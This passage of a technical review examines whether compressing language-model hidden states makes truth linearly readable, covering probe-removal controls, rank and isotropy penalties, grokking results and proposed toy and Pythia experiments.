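| Keep the ten largest and the truth direction | About 10 | Compresses without deleting the signal |
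| Keep the ten largest but remove the truth direction | About 10 | Shows whether later layers can rebuild the signal |

The random subspace is a weaker control than deleting random principal components, which destroys information. The states span only 510 dimensions, so projecting them onto a random half of the 4,096-dimensional space shrinks the differences between them but removes none. The table therefore includes both controls.

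Keeping the truth direction matters because the top components may miss it. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes a similar problem with a model's beliefs about a hidden process. Probes on a few leading components did worst in the middle layers, and capturing most of the information took about 64 to 128 components. If the AUC falls under the main edit but holds when the experimenter keeps the truth direction, the projection has merely deleted the signal. Cho and colleagues found up to eight useful dimensions and left open what each one represents, so keeping all eight is safer than keeping one. Unlike the main edit, both controls use truth labels, and the experimenter should fit their directions on training statements only.

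Removing a trained probe's direction isn't enough to remove the signal. Jiang studied small sequence models that tracked quantities such as the number of open brackets. After he deleted the probe's direction, a new probe on the same layer matched the old one's accuracy to within 0.02 in 58 of 60 runs. He explains that a model can store the same quantity twice. If h = (y, y) and the probe reads the first coordinate, deleting that coordinate leaves (0, y), from which a new probe recovers y. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports the same pattern for probes that identify a prompt's language. The old probes failed after the edit, but retrained ones stayed above 99.7% accuracy. Removing the difference between the class averages is more thorough, and training a new probe afterwards tests whether it worked.

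Jiang also used INLP to delete directions until no linear probe beat chance. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their task accuracy, while deleting random subspaces with the same number of dimensions reduced accuracy by under 3%. *H-Probes* (2026) also compares its edits with random subspaces and principal components of equal rank. Some of the controls are therefore routine, though nobody seems to have combined them with a label-free compression edit and a truth probe.

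### Raising the dimension with noise

Yadav tried to show that dimension affects accuracy by adding noise to the last features of three image classifiers. Across 21 measurements, the correlation between the change in participation ratio and the change in accuracy was −0.94, and Yadav concluded that the relationship is causal.

The noise both reduced accuracy and raised the dimension, but we can't tell from their correlation whether one change caused the other. The last step of a ResNet18 with ten classes multiplies its 512 features by ten weight vectors. Noise confined to the 502 directions at right angles to all ten vectors would raise the participation ratio about as much as ordinary noise without changing any predictions. Noise confined to the other ten directions could ruin accuracy while barely raising the dimension.

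The results also suggest that the added dimensions alone don't explain the lost accuracy. At the strongest noise level, ResNet18 gained 219 dimensions and lost 1.5 percentage points of accuracy, while DenseNet121 gained 666 and lost 75.7. DenseNet121 therefore lost about 17 times as much accuracy per added dimension. Yadav repeated the test with four kinds of noise, but all four damage the features as well as spreading them out, so the repetition doesn't isolate the effect of dimension.

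The PCA projections count against the claim, although Yadav presents them as evidence in the other direction. Lowering the dimension never improved ResNet18's accuracy, which fell by 0.02 points when the projection kept 95% of the variance and by 5.2 points when it kept 70%. These tests used the classifier's original weights, so they don't show whether a new probe would separate the classes more easily.

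### Editing the geometry directly

Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) made more careful edits in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*. (This is a different Cho from the one behind *The Confidence Manifold*.) They showed 12 trained vision networks images of black and white dots and found the directions that encoded the number of dots and the proportion of white ones. They then changed one geometric property at a time, keeping the images and weights fixed, and trained new linear decoders.

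One edit changed the angle between the two sets of directions by up to 15 degrees while keeping the overlap between the clouds for different images nearly constant. This had little effect on decoding accuracy, but a larger angle made the two quantities more independent, in that removing the directions for one did less harm to a fixed decoder for the other.

The other edit changed the overlap. For an image from condition c, such as twelve dots of which half are white, it moved the state x relative to that condition's average μ_c:

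x′ = x + (a − 1) · QQᵀ(x − μ_c).

Here Q contains the directions for both quantities. With a = 0.25, each state moves three-quarters of the way towards its condition's average within those directions. With a = 4, the spread is four times as large. The averages don't move, so the angle stays the same. More overlap made decoding less accurate.

Separating the two properties is a real advance on adding noise, but the overlap result is close to automatic. The edit uses the labels of the test images and moves each state towards the average for its own label, which makes the labels easier to decode. Cho, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the edit couldn't be used on unlabelled images. They also kept the number of dimensions fixed and decoded the edited features directly, without running later layers. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether compression helps, although it is a good model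 for changing one property while holding another constant.

A proposed version for truth could use paraphrases instead of truth labels to compress the states. At an early layer, the experimenter could replace each wording's state h with m + a(h − m), where m is the average state over several wordings of the same claim and a is below 1, then run the later layers and train new probes. This would bring the states for different wordings of a claim closer together, which is the kind of compression that the theory of manifold capacity predicts should help. Averaging over wordings also cancels noise, so as a control, a probe on the unedited model should receive the average of the later states over the same wordings.

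### Blocking each process in turn

The tests so far change the dimension of the hidden states and look for an effect on the truth signal. A double test also checks whether changing the truth signal affects the dimension. It blocks the component that compresses the hidden states and, separately, the component that writes the truth signal.

To find the two components, the experimenter can replace the output of one attention or MLP block at a time with its average over all statements. Using the average instead of zero removes the output's variation between statements without shifting the mean hidden state. The compressing component is the one whose replacement keeps the dimension highest at a chosen later layer. The truth-writing component is the one whose replacement lowers the AUC most at that layer. The map from activation patching narrows the search. Choosing both components on half of the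 statements and running the test on the other half avoids selecting them for a chance effect and then counting that effect as evidence.

| With the compressing component blocked | With the truth-writing component blocked | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Truth stays readable | Dimension still falls | The two changes have separate causes |
| Truth becomes harder to read | Dimension still falls | Fits the claim that compression makes truth readable |
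| Truth stays readable | Dimension no longer falls | Fits the growing-signal explanation |
| Truth becomes harder to read | Dimension no longer falls | One computation produces both changes, or the edits damaged the whole model |

Suppose the participation ratio normally falls from 40 to 10 and the AUC reaches 0.90. Blocking the compressing component keeps the ratio at 35 and leaves the AUC at 0.89. Blocking the truth-writing component lowers the AUC to 0.60, but the ratio still falls to 10. Compression would then be neither necessary nor sufficient for truth to be linearly readable in this model.

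That conclusion holds only if both blocks worked. If other components had taken over and the ratio had fallen to 12 despite the first block, an unchanged AUC would mean little. The experimenter should also measure the dimension within each class, because the second block moves the class averages closer together.

The double test is a proposal, and only parts of it have precedents. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) describes switching off features that feed a probe but not the model's output, including for truthfulness. The truthfulness probe was only 55% accurate at the layer tested, and switching off its roughly 11 features hardly changed its score. A stronger probe at a later layer would be a better target. The choice of layer also needs some care, since Jiang found that a variable was most readable several blocks after the layer where deleting it did the most damage.

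If blocking the compressing component makes truth harder to read, while dimension still falls without the truth-writing component, the compressing component may have a second function that truth depends on, as the first token's MLP does when it creates attention sinks. A rescue experiment could check this. With the compressing component still blocked, the experimenter projects the states at that layer down to their normal participation ratio, without using truth labels, and runs the later layers again. If the AUC of newly trained probes recovers, but doesn't recover when the experimenter instead deletes random components holding the same variance, the lower dimension itself probably caused the recovery. If the AUC stays low even when the projection keeps the truth direction, a second function is the more likely explanation.

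## Changing representation rank during training

When an experimenter compresses the hidden states of a trained model, the later layers receive inputs unlike any from training, so AUC may fall only because the edit broke the model. Putting pressure on the rank during training avoids this problem because every layer can adapt to it. The experimenter can also hold depth fixed by training two models that differ only in this pressure and fitting probes at the same layer of both, say layer 12. This test comes closest to setting D in the causal claim.

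It is hard to change rank during training while keeping everything else equal. Pressure on rank that lasts for thousands of steps can also change how fast the model learns, the norm of its hidden states and which facts it knows, and any of these could affect the AUC.

### Four ways to change the rank

The most direct way is to add a penalty to the training loss. Kazanskii (2026), in *How to Tame Grokking*, computes the covariance eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … at each hidden layer and adds up those beyond a target number k:

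loss = task loss + c · Σ λⱼ, with the sum over j > k.

Variance outside the first k directions is then penalized, with the constant c setting the strength of the penalty. But a network can lower this penalty by shrinking its hidden states, without lowering their dimension. With 100 directions of variance 1 and k = 10, the variances outside the first 10 directions sum to 90. Multiplying every hidden state by 0.2 reduces the sum to 3.6, while the participation ratio stays at 100. Dividing the sum by the total variance would prevent this, because the ratio is 0.9 at both scales.

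An isotropy penalty acts on how evenly the variance spreads over all directions. Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, use a version of a measure called IsoScore. Their algorithm looks complicated, but substituting its steps into one another gives

IsoScore = (PR − 1) / (d − 1),

where d is the width of the hidden states. It is therefore the participation ratio on a scale from 0 to 1, and rescaling the states doesn't change it.

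Narrow layers limit the rank by construction, but they also limit what a network can store. When Kazanskii trained plain feed-forward networks without any penalty, none of the runs at widths 32 and 64 generalised within 500,000 steps, while four out of five did at widths 128 and 256. Adding the penalty with k = 16 made all the narrow runs generalise, in about 20,000 steps on average. The two ways of restricting dimension had opposite effects on generalisation, perhaps because a narrow network has limited capacity from the start, while the penalty began only after step 2,000. Ravfogel and colleagues also varied the width of their toy model, and truth stayed linearly readable for the combinations of width and number of facts they tried, except at width 32.

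The last option is an architecture or training setup that prevents massive activations, and with them the low within-prompt entropy that they cause. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports on many 7-billion-parameter models trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens. Four of them cover every combination of massive activations and attention sinks, at almost the same perplexity:

| Model | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
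|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Extra normalisation of each block's output, with input normalisation only for queries and keys | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
| Gate on each attention channel | 202 | 4.5% | 10.0 |
| Training loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 38,470 | 13.0% | 10.1 |

The gate scales the attention output by an amount that depends on the current hidden state, which seems to remove the need for sinks. Truth probes on these four models could separate the effect of massive activations from the effect of sinks, which the ablation in Llama-3-8B could not do. The paper's comparisons cover perplexity, sinks and activation size, but not probes or matrix entropy. As with the Llama ablation, an experimenter would have to check whether the dimension of the last-token representations across prompts had changed.

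### A rank penalty that brings generalisation forward

Some small networks fit their training examples early but get unseen examples right only much later, a delay called grokking. Kazanskii tested whether lowering the dimension shortens this delay. The main task was addition modulo 97, where a network trains on 30% of the 9,409 possible sums and must predict the rest. Kazanskii trained a feed-forward network with 128-dimensional hidden states normally for 2,000 steps, then phased in the penalty over the next 333.

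The network took about 7,000 steps to generalise with the penalty and 362,000 on average without it, counting one run that never generalised as 500,000. The best evidence that the penalty was responsible comes from starting it later. When it started at step 16,000, the network generalised at about step 25,500 on average, later than with an early start but still far earlier than without the penalty.

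It is less clear that lower dimension was the reason. If it was, stricter targets should have worked faster, at least until they became too strict for the task.

| Target k | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 48 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps to generalise (thousands) | 17.0 | 17.6 | 15.2 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 14.5 | 7.0 |

The loosest target tied for the best result, and targets of 8 or less took about twice as long. That slowdown is uncertain because the standard deviation at k = 8 was 24,300 steps, and nine runs near 7,000 steps plus one near 85,000 would give roughly the reported mean and spread. In a smaller set of five seeds, k = 8 took 6,700 steps and k = 64 took 5,900. Raising the target from 8 to 64 therefore probably made little difference to the number of steps, even though looser targets left the deepest layer with more dimensions, which doesn't fit a simple effect of dimension.

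Kazanskii also recorded when the participation ratio of the deepest layer fell to half its initial value. With the penalty, this happened at around step 3,800, and generalisation followed 2,000 to 3,000 steps later. Without the penalty, the ratio halved at step 19,100, and generalisation followed 264,000 steps later. Kazanskii stresses that the fall in dimension always came first, but the long delay without the penalty shows that halving the dimension is not enough to produce generalisation. A larger fall might be enough, since the paper also describes a sharp drop in the deepest layer's dimension close to generalisation.

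Kazanskii reports no control for the total variance or the length of the hidden states. In the feed-forward network, the penalty has less room to shrink the total variance than its formula suggests. A normalisation step fixes the length of each hidden state, apart from a learned scale that such steps usually include. The total variance can fall only if that scale shrinks or if all the states come to share a larger common part. The transformers in the same paper had no such limit, because the penalty acted on their states before normalisation.

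The missing control matters more because ordinary weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights at every step, also reduces the number of steps needed. Raising it from 0.1 to 1.0, with no rank penalty, cut the average from 362,000 steps to 27,200. The spread around that average implies that one of the five runs took more than 80,000 steps and the other four averaged 13,000 or less. Weight decay therefore produced most of the speed-up without targeting the rank, though it may have lowered the rank as a side effect. The paper doesn't give the dimension for those runs.

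In transformers, the best settings of the penalty saved only a third to a half of the steps, and the gain didn't carry over to larger widths. With k = 4, the penalty helped at width 32, but at width 64 only two of the five penalised runs generalised within 200,000 steps, while all five unpenalised runs did. At width 128, only one penalised run did. Kazanskii suggests that the target needs retuning as the width grows, so an experiment on truth signals should sweep k at every model size.

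### An isotropy penalty in fine-tuned language models

Evidence from the earlier study in language models more clearly favours low dimension. Rudman and Eickhoff fine-tuned three small models (BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT) on nine standard tasks, including sentiment, paraphrase and question answering. They added c · (1 − IsoScore) to the loss, with IsoScore computed over token states from all layers together. A positive c pushes the participation ratio up, and a negative c pushes it down.

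Models tended to score lower when training raised representation rank and higher when it reduced the rank. With a negative c, 21 of the 27 combinations of model and task did better than ordinary fine-tuning, five did worse and one tied. Most of the gains were below one point. The penalised models also had extra settings to tune, which gives them a slight advantage.

The penalty changed the intrinsic dimension of the sentence vectors, which is the dimension that matters for probes. Rudman and Eickhoff estimated it with TwoNN on a sentiment task, using one vector per sentence. Encouraging isotropy raised the intrinsic dimension and kept the later layers from compressing, while discouraging isotropy lowered it.

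They also tested an older penalty on the average cosine similarity between hidden states, which other researchers had used to encourage isotropy. It mainly moved the average state. After fine-tuning on the sentiment task with this penalty, the last layers had IsoScores of 0.004 to 0.007, or participation ratios of about 4 to 6 out of 768 dimensions. Yet ALBERT's accuracy on one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, dropped from 71.3% to 66.0%. This suggests that a penalty on hidden states can reduce accuracy without spreading the variance over more directions, although the IsoScores are from a different task than the large drop.

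Rudman and Eickhoff cite a more specific reason to doubt that high dimension lowered the scores. Mickus and colleagues argue that isotropy conflicts with the clustering a good classifier needs. Fine-tuning pulls the classes apart, which concentrates variance along the directions between them, and a penalty on uneven variance works against this. Scores would then fall because the penalty opposes the signal, as in the growing-signal explanation, rather than because high dimension makes a signal hard to read. A penalty on the pooled states of true and false statements could oppose a truth signal in the same way.

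Neither study measured truth signals. Fine-tuning also teaches a model the labels used to compute the final score, whereas nobody gives a language model truth labels before training a truth probe.

### An earlier dispute about compression

A similar argument began in 2017, when Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby proposed that deep networks generalise because, late in training, their hidden layers discard information about the input. They estimated that information by sorting each unit's activations into bins.

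*On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2018) tested the proposal by changing the activation function. The original networks mostly used tanh, whose output levels off at −1 and 1. As the weights grow, more activations land in the outermost bins, and the estimated information falls. ReLU has no upper limit, and networks with ReLU generalised without a comparable compression phase. Later work that binned activations differently found compression in some ReLU networks, so the dispute was partly about measurement.

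Jacobsen and colleagues (2018) built the i-RevNet, an invertible network whose input image can be reconstructed exactly from the last representation before the class scores. It discards no information up to that point, yet it classified images about as well as comparable ordinary networks. A network therefore doesn't need to lose information to generalise.

That conclusion doesn't apply to dimension. The i-RevNet's representations still contracted with depth and became easier to separate linearly, because a network can keep all its information while moving most of the variance into a few directions. The method still applies, though, since both groups changed the component that was supposed to produce compression, retrained, and checked whether the benefit disappeared.

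### What comes first in training

Researchers can study the question with less compute by using public checkpoints, which show when each change appears. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues followed two Pythia models, with 410 million and 6.9 billion parameters, through their 143,000 training steps. The massive activation, the attention sinks and the drop in matrix entropy appeared together around step 1,000 and persisted.

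Ravfogel and colleagues trained truth probes on checkpoints of the larger model. Each input contained four factual statements, and the probe predicted whether the first three were all true or all false. They also measured how often the model completed a fact correctly.

| Training step | 0 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth AUC | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
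| Facts completed | 0% | 1% | 24% | 44% | 66% | 77% |

Compression of a prompt's tokens therefore came before readable truth, as the causal claim would have it. (The score of 0.38 for an untrained model suggests that these figures can stray from the truth by 0.1 or so, which makes even the 0.59 at step 3,000 a doubtful sign of a signal.)

This is weak evidence, because one of the two events had to come first and a third factor, factual knowledge, determines the order. At step 1,000 the model had learned almost none of the facts, so it had no basis for separating true statements from false ones, whatever its dimension. The two curves also don't match well, since the compression was in place within the first 1% of training while the AUC kept climbing for tens of thousands of steps. Finally, the entropy is measured within a prompt, whereas Cheng and colleagues found that the dimension of last-token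 states rose during Pythia's training.

The opposite order would have been more informative, because if truth had become readable while the same states still had high dimension, low dimension could not have been necessary. An experimenter can check for this by computing the participation ratio within each class at every checkpoint, using the same statements and the same token as the probe. Finding that compression came first would still not prove that it makes truth readable, because many things happen early in training.

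### A proposed experiment in a toy world

The proposed design uses the toy world of Ravfogel and colleagues and their one-layer model, which has 256-dimensional hidden states. Each training sequence has the form x y x′ y′ (two subjects, each followed by an attribute), and 99% of the sequences are true. A penalty that starts at batch 1,500, after the model has memorised the facts, would have about 6,000 batches to make the truth signal appear earlier or later.

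The experiment has four arms:

- **Baseline:** ordinary training.
- **Rank penalty:** the share of variance outside the top k directions, at the token x′ and after normalisation, for k = 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128.
- **Anti-compression penalty:** the same share with the opposite sign, strong enough to keep the participation ratio at or above its value at batch 1,500.
- **Norm-matched placebo:** a penalty that makes the run copy, batch by batch, the average state length before normalisation and the total variance after it from a rank-penalty run with the same seed. It leaves the dimension free.

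The penalty acts after normalisation because, in this toy world, false sequences have longer states than true ones, and dividing by length turns that difference into a linear truth direction. In the simplified version from the section on rival explanations, four extra terms raise the squared length of a false state from 2 to 6, and the gap in the direction a probe reads is 0.30. If a penalty acted before normalisation and only halved those terms, the squared length would fall to 3 and the gap to 0.13, and this effect of length would look like an effect of rank.

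The placebo controls for similar indirect effects. Ravfogel and colleagues derive a gradient that contains the factor 1/‖v‖, where v is the state before normalisation, so shorter states get larger gradients even when the dimension is the same. Their optimiser, Adam, evens out the size of the weight updates, but an update of a given size still changes the direction of a short state more than that of a long one.

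The covariance matrix of a batch of 128 states has at most 127 non-zero eigenvalues, so with k = 128 the penalty would be zero. The toy world can generate unlimited sequences, and 2,000 new ones per step would give a usable covariance matrix. Kazanskii needed far fewer in the modular addition task with k = 16, where estimates from 141 examples worked about as well as estimates from all 2,822. With only 28 examples, generalisation was slower and took 35,800 steps.

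The outcome is the first batch at which a new probe at x′ reaches an AUC of 0.9 and stays at or above it for ten evaluations in a row. The probe is trained on equal numbers of true and false sequences and tested on subjects that weren't in its training data. The ten-evaluation rule is there because Ravfogel and colleagues saw probe accuracy rise, dip and rise again in a one-layer model trained on natural-language facts.

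The arms should be compared at equal language-modelling loss on the first attribute, y, rather than on the whole sequence. The model predicts y from x alone, so the loss on y depends on how well the model has memorised the facts and can't benefit from tracking truth. Tracking truth does lower the loss on y′, so matching the total loss would partly match the arms on the outcome itself.

With 20 seeds for the baseline, the anti-compression arm and each value of k in the other two arms, the experiment needs 240 runs. Ravfogel and colleagues trained one model in up to half an hour on a machine with four old graphics cards, so all the runs would take about 120 hours on that machine, plus the time to compute the eigenvalues. Every arm should use the same 20 seeds, with each seed fixing the initial weights and data order. For each k, the experimenter can count the seeds for which truth became readable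 earlier with the rank penalty than with the placebo. If this happens for 15 of the 20 seeds, the two-sided p-value is about 0.04. Runs in which truth never becomes readable count as later than all the others, which avoids averages that depend on when training stopped.

If compression helps, truth should become readable earlier as k falls, until the loss on y starts to rise. The placebo should match the baseline, and truth should become readable later in the anti-compression arm. If the placebo makes truth readable as early as the rank penalty does, lengths or learning speed explain the gain. If every k gives the same gain, as nearly happened with modular addition, the penalty helps for some reason other than its target dimension.

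Each arm can also give a false answer:

| Arm | How it could mislead | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Poor tuning makes any penalty look helpful | As wide a search over learning rate and weight decay as the other arms get over their settings |
| Rank penalty | The model loses facts, or stops using the first statement | Loss on y; attention from x′ to x and y |
| Anti-compression penalty | The model fills spare directions with noise and compresses the rest as usual | Probes with many labels; dimension of the directions that affect the output |
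| Norm-matched placebo | The dimension falls here too | Participation ratio compared with the baseline |

The rank-penalty arm is risky because the model in this toy world can lower its dimension in two ways that have opposite effects on the truth signal. A true first statement leaves behind terms that partly cancel. The model could make them cancel completely, which removes variance from true sequences and makes false ones stand out more. Or it could stop attending to the first statement, which removes the same variance and the truth signal with it. Ravfogel and colleagues saw the second happen when every training sequence was true. If the model does one in some seeds and the other in the rest, averaging across seeds will hide two large, opposite effects. The experimenter could also repeat the arm with a penalty on all variance outside a random k-dimensional subspace, fixed before training,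 and see whether the results agree.

A null result would be weak evidence about large models, because the toy mechanism doesn't require a fall in dimension and may not operate in those models. A clear gain over the placebo would be more informative, because it would show that compression can make a truth signal appear sooner when we already understand the signal's mechanism.

### The same test in a small pretrained model

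Ravfogel and colleagues also trained transformers with two, five and nine layers on short factual sentences, one type of fact at a time. These models have MLPs and are trained on real sentences, but still from scratch, so they are a sensible next step before a pretrained model.

The pretrained version, also a proposal, could use a small Pythia model, such as the one with 410 million parameters. The experimenter should start from a checkpoint where the model has begun to learn facts but truth is not yet clearly readable. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model that would be around step 3,000, but the right step for a smaller model has to be found from its own checkpoints. All four arms then continue training from that checkpoint on the same ordinary text. Starting from the finished model would be easier, but the truth signal would already exist, so the experiment could only test whether changing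 the rank preserves or sharpens it.

The penalty should act on the states that the probe will use, such as those at the full stops in many different documents, at one middle layer. If it acted on every token, the model could reduce the share of variance outside its top k directions by making the first token's massive activation even larger, without changing the states at the full stops. A single batch may be too small for a stable covariance matrix. Rudman and Eickhoff solved this by mixing each batch's covariance with one computed from 250,000 token states and recomputed after every epoch. Without this step, performance dropped by as much as 6%.

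Unlike in the toy world, the experimenter cannot match the loss on y here, but can match the loss on ordinary text and restrict the truth test to facts that the models in all arms complete correctly. However, if a strict penalty makes the model forget obscure facts, the test will contain only famous ones, for which truth may be easy to read in any model. Reporting how many facts remain and repeating the comparison on facts of similar frequency would reduce this problem.

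An effect can also be missed because the model adapts to the penalty. If the penalty applies only to layer 12, the model may expand its states again at layer 13, or keep the truth signal at a token the penalty doesn't cover. Probes should cover all later layers and a few neighbouring tokens, and be trained with several different numbers of labels. The experimenter should measure the dimension within each class at the same places. Replication is also harder than in the toy world, because runs from one checkpoint share initial weights and early training, so twenty runs with different data orders aren't twenty independent models. A result needs to hold across several model sizes or, better, across models trained from different initial weights.
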